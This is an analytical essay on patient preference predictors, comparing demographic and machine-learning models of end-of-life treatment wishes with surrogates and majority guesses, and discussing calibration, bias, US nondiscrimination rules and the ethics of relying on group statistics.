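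It is also essential to compare the prediction with the majority guess, which gives every patient the most common answer and needs no information about the individual. A characteristic can have a clear statistical link to a preference without improving on this guess. In the Swiss survey, women were 11 percentage points less likely than men to want CPR, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. A model using only a person's sex would estimate the probability of wanting CPR at about 64% for men and about 53% for women. Both are above 50%, so the model would predict that everyone wants CPR, as the majority guess does.

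The model in this example has learned something true about men and women, but its accuracy doesn't show this, because accuracy depends only on the yes-or-no predictions and not on the probabilities behind them. Calibration measures how well the probabilities match what patients want. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of wanting a treatment, about 70% do want it. This matters whenever doctors use a cut-off other than 50%. If a model gives a 20% chance of wanting CPR to people whose real chance is 40%, doctors using a cut-off of 25% will mistakenly withhold it from them.

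A model can be well calibrated without telling people apart. If it gave every Swiss respondent a 58.6% chance of wanting CPR, it would be perfectly calibrated for that sample, but it would be no more accurate than the majority guess and would have a concordance index of 0.5. A fair test should therefore report both calibration and how well the model separates people.

Bravo and colleagues plotted predicted against observed answers and found no significant departure from perfect calibration (p = 0.672). This is weak evidence, because they appear to have tested the model on the same people they fitted it to, and 311 people are too few to rule out errors that would matter. But their example shows why the probabilities are useful. For an 85-year-old in very good health who is moderately secular and mostly favourable to assisted dying, the model gives a probability of 91% if the person is a woman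 and 62% if the person is a man. With a 50% cut-off, the prediction for both would be yes. The researchers comment that, if there were nothing else to go on, the decision would be fairly clear for the woman and less so for the man.

### A rule that ignores who the patient is

Researchers compared families' predictions with the majority answer well before anyone proposed the PPP under that name. In 2000, Smucker and colleagues found that modal preferences, the choices most patients made, predicted what individual older patients wanted about as well as their chosen surrogates did. A 2002 paper by Houts and colleagues, subtitled "The Majority Rules", extended this work to preferences over time.

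Shalowitz and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2007, as the first test of their population-based treatment indicator. Their preliminary version was a rule with a single input, the patient's prognosis:

- If there is at least a 1% chance that the patient will be able to reason, remember and communicate after life-saving treatment, predict that she wants it.
- If there is more than a 99% chance that she will be left permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate, predict that she does not.

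This rule comes from American surveys in which most respondents regarded permanent coma, or a permanent inability to reason, remember or communicate, as no better than death. Many also wanted life-saving treatment if it had at least a 1% chance of returning them to a state they found acceptable.

To test the rule, Shalowitz and colleagues went back to the scenarios in their review. For each scenario, they needed only how often surrogates were right and what share of patients wanted the treatment. That share gives the rule's accuracy because the rule makes the same prediction for everyone in a scenario. If it predicts refusal and 80% of patients refused, it is right 80% of the time. The researchers left out scenarios where the treatment was not life-saving, where the description omitted the treatment or the resulting state of health, or where the surveys had not covered that state of health.

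The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%.

Many of the test's scenarios gave no numerical prognosis, so Shalowitz and colleagues added a second version of the rule. It predicted refusal if the scenario described the chance of recovery or the likely outcome in negative terms, and acceptance if the terms were positive. The stroke patient is "unlikely" to come out of her coma, so the added version predicts that she refuses CPR. But most people would call a 5% chance unlikely, and if she had a 5% chance of recovering her mental abilities, the 1% rule would predict that she wants CPR. The result of 78.5% is therefore weaker evidence about the 1% threshold than it seems, since in many scenarios the prediction depended on the tone of the description.

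Writers on the PPP often cite the rule's result as evidence for demographic prediction, although the rule used no demographic data. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes a predictor based on demographic variables and says its predictions "might well be more accurate" than those of most next of kin, citing Smucker, Houts and the 2007 test. In the 2007 test, however, the rule tied with surrogates, and it would have given the same answer for a Catholic woman of 85 as for an atheist man of 30.

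The tie still challenges the usual argument for relying on families. Surrogates had known the patient for years, but in these scenarios that knowledge gave them no measurable advantage over someone who knew only the prognosis and what most people want. Shalowitz and colleagues reasonably expected that including personal characteristics would make the prediction more accurate than surrogates, but they had no data on how much accuracy those characteristics add.

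An average of 78.5% can also hide a large difference between questions. Suppose someone applied the rule to two questions in the Swiss survey that Vilpert and colleagues analysed. For a person who is very unlikely to regain mental capacity, the rule would predict refusal of life-prolonging treatment and be right for 92.2% of respondents. The CPR question gave no prognosis. If respondents were picturing their current health, the rule would predict that they want CPR and be right for 58.6%. Its average over the two questions would be about 75%, close to the published result, even though it would do only a little better than a coin toss on the CPR question, where respondents were more divided.

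### What partners know about each other

The Swiss survey also allows families to be compared with the majority guess on each question. *I Wish I Knew* used the answers of 667 people aged 50 and over who took part with their partners. They answered the three treatment questions for themselves, then said what they thought their partner would choose. They could also tick "I have no idea".

On CPR, 27.3% gave the wrong answer. The article's text does not say how many of the rest were right and how many chose "no idea", but its other figures allow an estimate. People got an average of 1.9 of the three treatment questions right, and 81.3% were right about life-prolonging treatment, so the shares who were right on CPR and on reduced awareness must add up to about 109%. If "no idea" was equally common on those two questions, about 17% chose it on each, and about 56% were right about CPR. Rounding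 in the average score could move the CPR estimate by two or three points either way, and it would move further if "no idea" was much more common on one of the two questions.

| Question | Majority guess | Partner right | Partner wrong | "No idea" | Right among those who answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPR | 63.3% | about 56% | 27.3% | about 17% | about 67% |
| Life-prolonging treatment if permanently incapacitated | 94.6% | 81.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 90.6% |
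| Reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms | 59.1% | about 53% | 30.4% | about 17% | about 63% |

The clearest result is for life-prolonging treatment. A stranger who assumed that all the participants would refuse it would have been right 94.6% of the time, compared with 81.3% for their own partners. Excluding the partners who had no idea raises their accuracy to 90.6%, still below the majority guess. *I Wish I Knew* describes the 81.3% as a sign that people are relatively well informed about this preference. A simpler explanation is that almost everyone has the same preference, which makes it easy to guess.

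Partners look better on CPR, where people disagree more. Those who gave an answer were right about 67% of the time, a few points above the majority guess, so they seem to know something about the individual that the majority figure can't provide. But if "no idea" counts as a wrong answer, partners' accuracy falls to about 56%, below the majority guess.

How to score "no idea" depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Counting it as wrong is harsh, because a wife who says she does not know has made no mistake about her husband. Leaving it out is too generous, because partners then skip the hardest cases while the model has to answer all of them. In practice, someone has to decide whether to attempt CPR even if the wife has no idea. One fair method is to assign guesses to the unsure partners. Overall accuracy on CPR would be about 64% if they had tossed a coin, and about 66 or 67% if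 they had chosen the majority answer. Another is to let the model abstain too, by leaving out a similar share of patients whose probability is close to 50%.

Partners also have some idea of how reliable they are. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's medical wishes rather well or very well, which is overconfident. But on three questions, those who said "very well" averaged about half a correct answer more than those who said "not very well" or "not at all". Part of this gap probably comes from unsure people ticking "no idea" and scoring nothing. Still, a doctor has some reason to give more weight to a husband who is sure of his wife's wishes than to one who is not.

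Partners may be less accurate than these figures suggest. *I Wish I Knew* points out that some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, and that the analysis left out people who skipped questions.

### The Swiss machine-learning models

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025), published in *NEJM AI*, was the first study to directly compare a machine-learning predictor with people's own partners. It used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the same ageing survey to predict whether each person would want CPR after a cardiac or respiratory arrest. These participants must come from the 1,891 people who filled in the questionnaire behind the other Swiss studies, because only the 2019–20 round of the survey asked people about their partners' wishes.

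The researchers trained three models for different situations. The simple model used demographic data, the clinical model used data a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and the personalised model added richer information about what matters to the individual. Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the study, gives examples of the inputs: sex, age, marital status and children for the simple model, and medical conditions, smoking and vaccinations for the clinical one. The personalised model added answers about values, such as how much someone minded being a burden or dying alone, and about habits and temperament, such as prayer and loneliness.

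All three models predicted the CPR answers more accurately than the participants' partners did. The highest accuracy in fivefold cross-validation was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points.

This is a much better test of a predictor than the one in 2007. The models had to predict the answers of people they had not seen, and they were compared with the patients' own partners on the same question. CPR was also a good choice of question, because opinion is divided enough to give a model differences to predict. The standard deviation describes how much accuracy varied in cross-validation and is not a margin of error. With 1,811 people, sampling chance would move the accuracy by about 2 percentage points either way. Starke and colleagues also compared several machine-learning techniques to find the best one. Choosing a technique by its test score tends to overstate its accuracy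 slightly, unless the researchers keep back another set of people for a final check.

The best result was 70.6%, so demographic data achieved at most that accuracy in this study. The effects that Vilpert and colleagues published for 1,430 people from the same survey allow a rough estimate of how much demographic data contributed. A model can improve on the majority guess, that everyone wants CPR, only by identifying people with less than a 50% chance of wanting it. If the model uses only sex, age group and partnership, these are mainly women aged 75 and over. Such a woman has about a 46% chance of wanting CPR if she lives with a partner and 38% if she does not. Predicting refusal raises accuracy from 46% to 54% for the women with partners and from 38% to 62% for those without, but the women without partners are a small part of the sample. Over the whole sample, accuracy rises by two or three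 percentage points.

A model using all 11 characteristics in the Swiss analysis, including region, education, prayer and self-rated health, would have an accuracy of about 63%. This estimate assumes that the characteristics are unrelated to each other and that the predicted probabilities follow a bell curve. Some characteristics are correlated, such as old age and poor health, which would raise the figure slightly, while overfitting would lower it. Machine learning might also find combinations that the Swiss regression missed. Still, a model using only demographic facts would be unlikely to get much beyond 65% on this question.

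The estimate also suggests how Starke and colleagues scored partners who had no idea. If their demographic model was right about 63% of the time and still beat the partners, the partners must have scored below 63%. Yet in the couples study, partners who gave an answer were right about 67% of the time. The simplest explanation is that Starke and colleagues counted "no idea" as a failure. In that case, some of the models' advantage came from always giving an answer.

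No surrogate saw a prediction in Starke and colleagues' study, so it could not show whether partners would have taken the predictions into account, or whether they would have corrected their mistakes or abandoned answers that were right. The test therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the study shows a predictor "can improve surrogate decision-making". *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, sums up the result as the AI doing as well as or better than "the actual relatives", but the comparison within the sample was with partners. It doesn't show how a model would do against adult children, who also often decide for older patients.

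### How large the gain is

The size of the best Swiss model's improvement depends heavily on what it is compared with. The partner figures in this table are estimates from the couples study.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Advantage of the best Swiss model (70.6%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority guess in the sample of 1,430 | 58.6% | 12 points |
| Majority guess in the couples study | 63.3% | 7 points |
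| Partners, counting "no idea" as wrong | about 56% | about 15 points |
| Partners, tossing a coin when they have no idea | about 64% | about 6 points |
| Partners who gave an answer | about 67% | about 4 points |
| Surrogates in the 2006 review | 68% | about 3 points |

The advantage over the majority guess is probably closer to 12 points than to 7. The larger sample of 1,430 people and the 1,811 people whom Starke and colleagues studied come from the same 1,891, so they share at least 1,350 people. For 63.3% of the 1,811 to want CPR, about 80% of those outside the sample of 1,430 would have to want it, which is unlikely. The couples study has a higher figure partly because everyone in it has a partner and it includes younger people. People with partners and younger people are both more likely to want CPR. The weighted figure of 65.2% in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary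 Resuscitation* is the wrong baseline for a model tested on unweighted answers.

A gain of 12 points means that the best model would predict correctly for about 71 of 100 people, and the majority guess for about 59. This improvement is too large to be explained by sampling error, and it is substantial for a question where even the person's own answer may change from one survey to the next. But if the rough estimate of 63% is right, only about a third of the gain comes from demographic and similar background facts. The rest would have to come from medical records, personal values or better modelling. On that estimate, a purely demographic model would still be more accurate than partners if "no idea" counts as wrong, but slightly less accurate than the partners who were willing to answer.

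The comparison with earlier research on surrogates is the least informative, because the patients and the questions were different. Starke and colleagues say that their models matched or beat typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy, which is true of the 68% average. But on the scenarios that Shalowitz and colleagues selected in 2007, surrogates were right 78.4% of the time, about 8 points better than the best Swiss model.

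None of these gains measures calibration, and accuracy at a 50% cut-off is no substitute for it. If doctors used a cut-off of 25%, the model with only sex, age and partnership would recommend CPR for everyone and change no decisions, because nobody's predicted probability falls that low. A richer model could place some people below 25%. Before doctors withheld CPR on that basis, they would need to know that the model's low probabilities are right. That requires testing its calibration on people whose data were not used to build it, including enough people with low predicted probabilities.

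The gains also come from only one question. The question about permanent incapacity is closer to the stroke patient's situation, and between 92% and 95% of Swiss respondents refused life-prolonging treatment in that case. Even a perfect model could be only 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate than always guessing refusal. Her husband might do worse than a stranger who assumed that she would refuse. But if she is one of the few who would want treatment, the stranger would be wrong, and her husband might know that.

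## Finding out which patients the errors fall on

Suppose 100 patients have the same age, sex, education and illness. Eighty would refuse a treatment and 20 would want it. A demographic predictor has the same data for all of them, so it predicts "refuse" for everyone. It is right for the 80 and wrong for the 20. The 20 are atypical patients, meaning that their preference differs from that of most people with the same recorded characteristics.

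Now suppose that surrogates make the predictions with the 68% average accuracy Shalowitz and colleagues found, and that they are equally accurate for both kinds of patient. They make 32 errors, 12 more than the predictor, but only about 6 fall on the atypical patients and about 26 on patients who would refuse. An atypical patient's surrogate has a 68% chance of predicting her preference correctly, while the predictor is always wrong about her.

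If all that matters is how many patients get what they would have chosen, the predictor is better, by 80 to 68. Someone who thinks every patient should have some chance of having her own wishes recognised might still prefer the surrogates.

The figure of 6 assumes that surrogates are equally accurate for both kinds of patient. That is doubtful even without data, because surrogates would have to say that 39 of the 100 patients want the treatment, almost twice the true number. If they instead said this of 20 patients picked at random, they would on average be right about 64 of the 80 patients who would refuse and 4 of the 20 who would want treatment. Their accuracy would still be 68%, but 16 of the 32 errors would fall on atypical patients. Surrogates could therefore score 68% on a question with an 80/20 split without knowing anything about the individual patient.

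### Surrogates who report their own wishes

Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007), in *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, found almost the same split in a survey of 2,750 married couples, mostly in their sixties. Both spouses were asked to imagine having a serious illness with very low chances of survival, and one spouse in each couple also predicted the other's answer. In one scenario, the patient was mentally intact but in severe and constant pain. Among the spouses whose answers were predicted, 79.9% would stop life-prolonging treatment. Their partners predicted that choice in 80.2% of cases, and 74.1% of all the predictions were correct.

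These three figures determine how the errors divide between people who would stop treatment and people who would continue. Let *a* be the share of couples in which the person would stop and the partner predicted this. Then the share in which the person would continue and the partner predicted this is 1 − 0.799 − 0.802 + *a*. The two shares add up to 0.741, so *a* is 0.671. Partners were therefore right for 84% of those who would stop treatment (0.671 out of 0.799) and for only about 35% of those who would continue (0.070 out of 0.201). These are approximations, because the researchers treated "don't know" answers as missing.

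| Who predicts, per 100 patients | Errors on the 80 who refuse | Errors on the 20 who want treatment | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model that always predicts "refuse" | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Surrogates right 68% of the time for both kinds | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Surrogates who pick 20 patients at random | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Spouses in Moorman and colleagues | 13 | 13 | 26 |

The spouses correctly predict the wishes of some atypical patients, but about half as many as the equal-accuracy assumption implies. Compared with always predicting "refuse", relying on the spouses corrects 7 errors about people who want treatment and creates 13 about people who don't.

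The main reason seems to be projection, which means attributing one's own preference to someone else. Moorman and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each prediction depended on the underlying preferences of the predictor and the spouse. The standardised weight was 0.74 for the predictor's own preference and 0.14 for the spouse's. In a second scenario, with little pain but limited ability to speak, walk or recognise others, partners' predictions were right 87.0% of the time. They would have been right about as often if they had reported their own wishes, because 87.1% of couples shared the same preference.

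Fagerlin et al. (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, found the same pattern in 361 elderly outpatients and their chosen surrogates, and in 60 students predicting a parent's wishes. The predictions were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to those of the person concerned. Predictions that followed the surrogate's own wishes were right more often than those that went against them, but projection helps an atypical patient only if her surrogate shares her unusual preference. In the Wisconsin pain scenario, partners who always predicted their own preference would have been right for about 31% of the atypical patients, so most of the partners' actual 35% accuracy could come from couples having similar preferences.

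The evidence from sick patients is more mixed. Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at cases in which surrogates of seriously ill patients had guessed wrong. The wrong guesses matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient 88.4% of the time when the question was whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain, and 62.5% of the time when it was about CPR. When there are only two answers, a wrong guess will match the surrogate's wish by chance perhaps half the time, so the CPR result is much weaker evidence of projection.

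*End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke* warns that clinicians too can lean towards what they would want for themselves. It cites an experiment in which doctors made the same recommendations whether or not they had learned the patient's values from the family.

Predictions for atypical patients were even less accurate in a study of emergency stroke treatment by Jessica Bryant and colleagues, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), which has the same main title as the 2006 review. They interviewed 200 emergency-department patients and the relatives or friends who had come with them. One question offered a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and a procedure to remove the clot. Surrogates' answers matched those of 172 of the 181 patients who refused the procedure, but only 2 of the 19 who wanted it. The surrogates heard the scenarios in the same words as the patients, so some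 may have given their own preferences instead of predicting the patient's.

Surrogates in that study were equally accurate for both kinds of patient only on a question about joining an unusual clinical trial. On that question, 58% of patients said yes. Surrogates correctly predicted the answers of 49% of those who said yes and 49% of those who said no, which is about as accurate as tossing a coin.

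### Finer groups and probabilities

Adding more characteristics to the model may not separate the atypical patients from the rest. Suppose half of the original 100 patients are religious, and 30% of them want the treatment, compared with 10% of the others. Most people in each half would still refuse, so a yes-or-no model predicts refusal for everyone and is wrong about the same 20 patients, 15 of whom are religious.

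A new characteristic changes the predictions only if it picks out a group in which most people want treatment. Suppose a different characteristic picks out 20 patients, 12 of whom want treatment, while only 8 of the remaining 80 do. The model now predicts treatment for everyone in the smaller group, and its errors fall from 20 to 16. But 8 of those 16 errors are new. They fall on the patients in the smaller group who would refuse treatment, whom the cruder model predicted correctly. Adding the characteristic made these patients atypical, because they are now grouped with people who mostly want treatment.

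Dividing people further also leaves fewer respondents in each group. If a survey contains ten people like the patient and six want treatment, the true share could plausibly be from about 31% to 83%, so the builder can't be sure what the majority prefers.

Showing the probability keeps information that a yes-or-no answer discards. A model could predict "refuse" both for a patient with a 2% chance of wanting treatment and for one with a 45% chance. A doctor who sees 45% has a strong reason to keep asking the family and searching the notes. The probability also shows roughly how many patients are atypical, and it lets doctors use a cut-off that reflects how bad each mistake would be. It doesn't identify which patients are atypical, since all 50 religious patients in the example would have the same 30%.

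### When one mistake is worse than the other

The cut-off worked out earlier for CPR applies to any treatment. If withholding a wanted treatment is *k* times as bad as giving an unwanted one, treating is better when the probability *p* that the patient wants it is above 1/(1 + *k*), because *k* × *p* is then larger than 1 − *p*.

Suppose k is 5, which makes the cut-off one in six, or about 17%. In the original group, 20% want treatment, so doctors should treat everyone. If an unwanted treatment counts as 1 unit of harm and withholding a wanted one counts as 5, withholding treatment from all 100 patients causes 20 × 5 = 100 units, while treating them all causes 80. Treating everyone instead of no one lowers accuracy from 80% to 20%, and every error now falls on a typical patient. The recommendation switches when k passes 4.

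Splitting the patients by religion now reduces the total harm, although it did not improve accuracy. The 17% cut-off lies between the two groups' rates of 10% and 30%, so doctors would treat the religious patients and not the others. As a result, 35 people would get unwanted treatment and 5 would not get treatment they wanted, for a total harm of 35 + 25 = 60 units instead of 80. Everyone given unwanted treatment would be religious.

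The right value of k depends on the treatment and the patient. It is larger because death is irreversible, while doctors can often stop an unwanted treatment later. It is smaller when the treatment has a low chance of success, because the patient loses less by missing something that would probably have failed, and when the outcome would be bad. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients rated needing a breathing or feeding tube to live as equal to or worse than death. If treatment would leave a patient with that view dependent on such a tube, k might be 1 or less, and the cut-off would then be at least 50%.

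Families may already apply a lower cut-off than patients would. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, gave 153 British adults scenarios in which they would die without a burdensome treatment. The treatment's chance of restoring their current health ranged from 90% to 10%, and failure would leave them bedbound or unaware. Participants chose for themselves, predicted their partner's choice and decided on the partner's behalf, in random order. Their predictions did not differ on average from their own choices. But when deciding for the partner, they accepted treatment at a chance of recovery about 5 percentage points lower than they thought the partner would require.

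This gap matters when comparing surrogates with a model, because most accuracy studies record only the surrogate's prediction. If most patients would refuse treatment, a family that leans towards it will secure treatment for some of the minority who want it and impose it on some of the majority who don't, even if the family's predictions are no better than anyone else's.

### Race, religion and disability

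Researchers have reported differences in treatment preferences between ethnic, religious and age groups. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler based their proposal partly on such findings. The doctor who wanted to infer Mr T's wishes from his race was also relying on such a finding. The size of a difference can depend heavily on the question. In the Swiss survey, people who prayed were about 6 percentage points more likely than others to want CPR, but the two groups barely differed on life-prolonging treatment after permanent loss of capacity. There is also little evidence for many groups. Nearly everyone in the Wisconsin study was white, so it can't show whether surrogates project to the same extent in other groups.

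A real difference in answers may still reflect how a group has been treated. A woman who has seen relatives receive poor care might ask for every treatment because she fears that staff would neglect her if she refused one. Another might refuse a long hospital stay because she doesn't trust the hospital. A survey would record both answers as preferences, and in one sense they are, because each woman would make that choice. But a model that bases its predictions on these answers would treat a reaction to bad care as a lasting value, even after the care improved.

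The problem is worse if a model's builder infers patients' preferences from their medical records. The 2026 review of very old patients cites a study in which care orders in the record agreed with patients' expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time. Suppose 30% of patients in each of two ethnic groups would refuse CPR, but in one group doctors also write do-not-resuscitate orders for another 20% without asking them. A model trained on the orders would estimate that 50% of that group would refuse CPR. It could be perfectly calibrated against the records and still overstate the group's refusal rate by 20 percentage points.

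Some of the people who would use these tools have raised this risk themselves. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was concern that it might be biased against minority groups or used to deny expensive care. The concern that predictors could reinforce existing bias is also among the most common objections in the literature that Refolo and colleagues reviewed.

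Leaving race and ethnicity out of a model can make it wrong more often for minority patients. Suppose 80 patients belong to a majority group in which 30% want a treatment, and 20 belong to a minority group in which 70% want it. Overall, 38% want it, so a model without ethnicity predicts that everyone will refuse. It is wrong for 30% of the majority group and 70% of the minority group. A model with ethnicity predicts that the majority group will refuse and the minority group will accept, so it is wrong for 30% of each.

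This is the best argument for including ethnicity. The American Hospital Association made a related argument in its comments on the proposed federal rule for such tools, asking the government to support the appropriate use of race and other characteristics in clinical decisions and not to deter beneficial algorithms.

Patients can be treated very unequally even when accuracy is equal. In the example, the model that uses ethnicity denies treatment to everyone in the majority group who wants it and gives treatment to everyone in the minority group who would refuse it. Two patients who are alike in every other recorded way get opposite recommendations because of their ethnicity. If the model predicted refusal for the minority group instead, doctors would be withholding life-saving treatment from minority patients because of their ethnicity, on evidence that might partly reflect past neglect.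 The case for using ethnicity would then be much weaker, because the mistake can be fatal and would fall on a group with reason to expect worse care.

Dropping the input may not remove its influence, because postcode, language and income can together provide much the same information. Where possible, it is better to record what might explain the difference, such as how much the patient trusted doctors or how important her faith was to her. A label such as "Catholic" reveals little about someone who was baptised but has not been to church for 50 years. Families may not know the answers, though, and may give their own views instead.

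The same study of seriously ill patients found that a majority rated needing care from others as equal to death or worse, but many disabled people need such care every day and value their lives. If a model doesn't include disability, its predictions for them will be based mostly on answers from people without a disability, some of whom can't imagine living that way. Including it helps only if enough disabled people answered the survey. Even then, the builder has to check whether those who refused treatment did so because of their values or because they expected poor support afterwards.

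### The American rule on decision tools

In the United States, a hospital that used a demographic predictor would probably come under a federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The text is in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, under *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), and has three parts:

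1. A covered organisation must not discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of patient care decision support tools.
2. It must make reasonable, ongoing efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics.
3. For each such tool, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The first duty has applied since July 2024 and the other two since May 2025. The definition of a tool includes non-automated methods, so a printed chart of what patients of different ages prefer could count as one. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) reports that the regulator reads the rule broadly enough to cover treatment planning and resource allocation.

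The rule doesn't ban any input, but nearly every demographic predictor uses age and sex and would therefore trigger the second and third duties. The simplest version of the Swiss CPR model shows why these duties matter. Using only sex, age and partnership, it would predict refusal mainly for women aged 75 and over, although between 38% and 46% of them want CPR. If a hospital followed it, nearly everyone wrongly denied CPR would be an old woman. Removing age and sex from a tool would avoid the second and third duties, but the general ban in the first would still apply. Religion isn't a protected characteristic under the rule, but using it as an input could still raise problems if it closely tracked national origin.

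The rule remained in place in late 2026, but its enforcement had become less certain. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the wider regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions and confirms that the rest, including 92.210, remain in force.

Then, in July 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, a separate civil rights law covering race, colour and national origin. Under such liability, an organisation can break the law through a practice that harms one group more than another, even if it did not intend to. HHS said it would still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The change did not amend 92.210, and Title VI does not cover age, sex or disability.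 But it is now unclear what HHS would do about a model that omits race but is wrong much more often for one racial group. A model that uses race as an input gets little protection from the change, because it deliberately treats patients differently by race.

Hospitals also need to know what is inside the tools they buy. When the rule came out, the regulator expected them to learn this partly from disclosures that a separate programme required of certified software. In October 2026 the federal health IT office cut 14 of that programme's certification criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). A hospital buying a predictor would be wise to write its own disclosure requirements into the contract.

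### What an auditor should check

An auditor needs each person's stated preference, the model's probability and the characteristics to compare. These should include race and disability even if the model doesn't use them, because otherwise nobody can find out whether it fails those groups. The main checks are:

1. **Where the "preferences" came from.** Compare predictions with what people said they wanted, not with the orders doctors wrote. Record who declined the survey, skipped the question or answered "don't know".
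2. **Errors in both directions.** In each group, calculate separately how often the model is wrong for people who want the treatment and for people who refuse it. Overall accuracy can be equal while these rates are completely different.
3. **Calibration near the cut-off.** If doctors will treat at 25% or above, check whether about 25% of the people in each group with predictions near that figure want treatment.
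4. **Total harm.** Apply the cut-off doctors will use, weight the two mistakes, and see which groups bear the harm. Repeat this with several values of k, since people will disagree about it.
5. **The effect of each sensitive input.** Change only the recorded race, religion or disability and count how many recommendations change, and in which direction. Then refit the model without that input and repeat the other checks.
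6. **Combinations of characteristics.** A model can work well for women and for people over 75 but badly for women over 75.
7. **The alternatives.** Run the same checks on the majority guess and on surrogates. Surrogates' errors may also vary by group. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates' accuracy was higher where there was no churchgoing. Moorman and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found no difference between husbands and wives.

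These checks need far more data than a test of overall accuracy. To measure accuracy for atypical patients to within 10 percentage points either way, an auditor needs about 100 of them in each group. If 20% of a group is atypical, the auditor needs 500 people from that group. On the Swiss question about permanent incapacity, only 7.8% wanted treatment, so the auditor would need about 1,300 people for a single group, which is nearly the whole Swiss sample. The Italian-speaking region had 48 respondents. For a group that small, the auditor should report that the model's error rate is unknown, and a hospital should not assume that it matches the average.

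## Whether facts about other people can stand for a patient's own wishes

A predictor could pass all of an auditor's checks and still rely entirely on what other people want. The Swiss survey implies that an 80-year-old woman without a partner has about a 38% chance of wanting CPR. The figure would be the same whether she had thought hard about resuscitation or never considered it. Many critics therefore think such a prediction is the wrong basis for deciding her treatment, even if it is accurate.

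*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper about decisions for children, divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that this is the right choice. Critics of demographic predictors can therefore argue either that group data are no evidence of what the patient would have decided, or that they are the wrong kind of evidence to justify a decision about the patient.

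### Whether group data are evidence at all

Group data can be evidence of what an individual patient wants. According to the same Swiss figures, a man of 60 who lives with a partner has about a 78% chance of wanting CPR. Someone who bet on both people's answers without considering their age, sex and partnership would lose more often than someone who considered them.

Rzepinski and colleagues object to the personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a proposed tool that would learn from a patient's own writings and records. They argue that it relies on inference by analogy, which is logically invalid, and that a decision should match the patient's wishes with certainty. Earp and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that doctors are rarely certain about anything, and that no surrogate could meet this standard either. Their reply applies equally well to demographic predictors.

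Funer and Hempeler claim, more carefully, that a prediction is weaker evidence than a preference the patient deliberately formed and expressed. This is usually right. Suppose 70 of 100 similar patients want a treatment and 30 don't, and one directive in ten misstates its author's wishes. If all 100 wrote directives, 7 would refuse the treatment by mistake and 27 would refuse it because they don't want it. A patient whose directive refuses the treatment therefore has about a 79% chance of not wanting it, even though most similar patients do. But this compares the prediction with a clear directive, and proponents want to use predictors when there isn't one.

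### The blue bus

In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, Sharadin (2018) compares predictors with a legal puzzle. A blue bus hits a woman's car, and the only question in court is who owned the bus. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in the city, and the Red Bus Company runs the other 1%. A somewhat reliable eyewitness says the bus belonged to Red Bus.

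In a civil case, the driver only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. If the witness is right 80% of the time, there is still about a 96% chance that Blue Bus owned the bus. Yet the great majority of American courts would not find against the company. Sharadin reports that most legal scholars would not be satisfied even if Blue Bus ran 999 of every 1,000 blue buses. They want evidence about this particular bus, such as a second eyewitness who says it belonged to Blue Bus.

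If the second witness is as reliable as the first, their statements cancel out and the probability returns to 99%, the figure based on the bus numbers before anyone testified. So if the second witness makes the verdict acceptable, it can't be because the probability is now higher than statistics alone could make it.

The argument against predictors has the same structure: a verdict about a patient requires evidence about that patient, and a demographic prediction contains only evidence about her group. The conclusion that she would refuse treatment is a verdict about her, so the prediction can't support it, whether 70% or 99% of her group would refuse.

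Sharadin considers one reason this might be so. Relying on bare statistics seems to treat a patient's preferences as if her group membership had caused them, even though she could form and revise them for her own reasons. Few people, for example, think they refuse a treatment because they are unmarried graduates in their thirties.

Sharadin is inclined to reject this explanation. He gives the example of a dinner guest who brings wine instead of ale because the host listens to National Public Radio, whose listeners tend to prefer wine. The guest doesn't have to think that the radio made her like wine. Even if the two are causally connected, her taste is still her own, since almost every choice has causes outside the chooser's control. She may feel insulted if the guest explains the gift by mentioning her radio habits, because this can sound like a claim that she has no better reason for liking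 wine. But the guest can clear that up by saying he only wanted to bring something she would enjoy.

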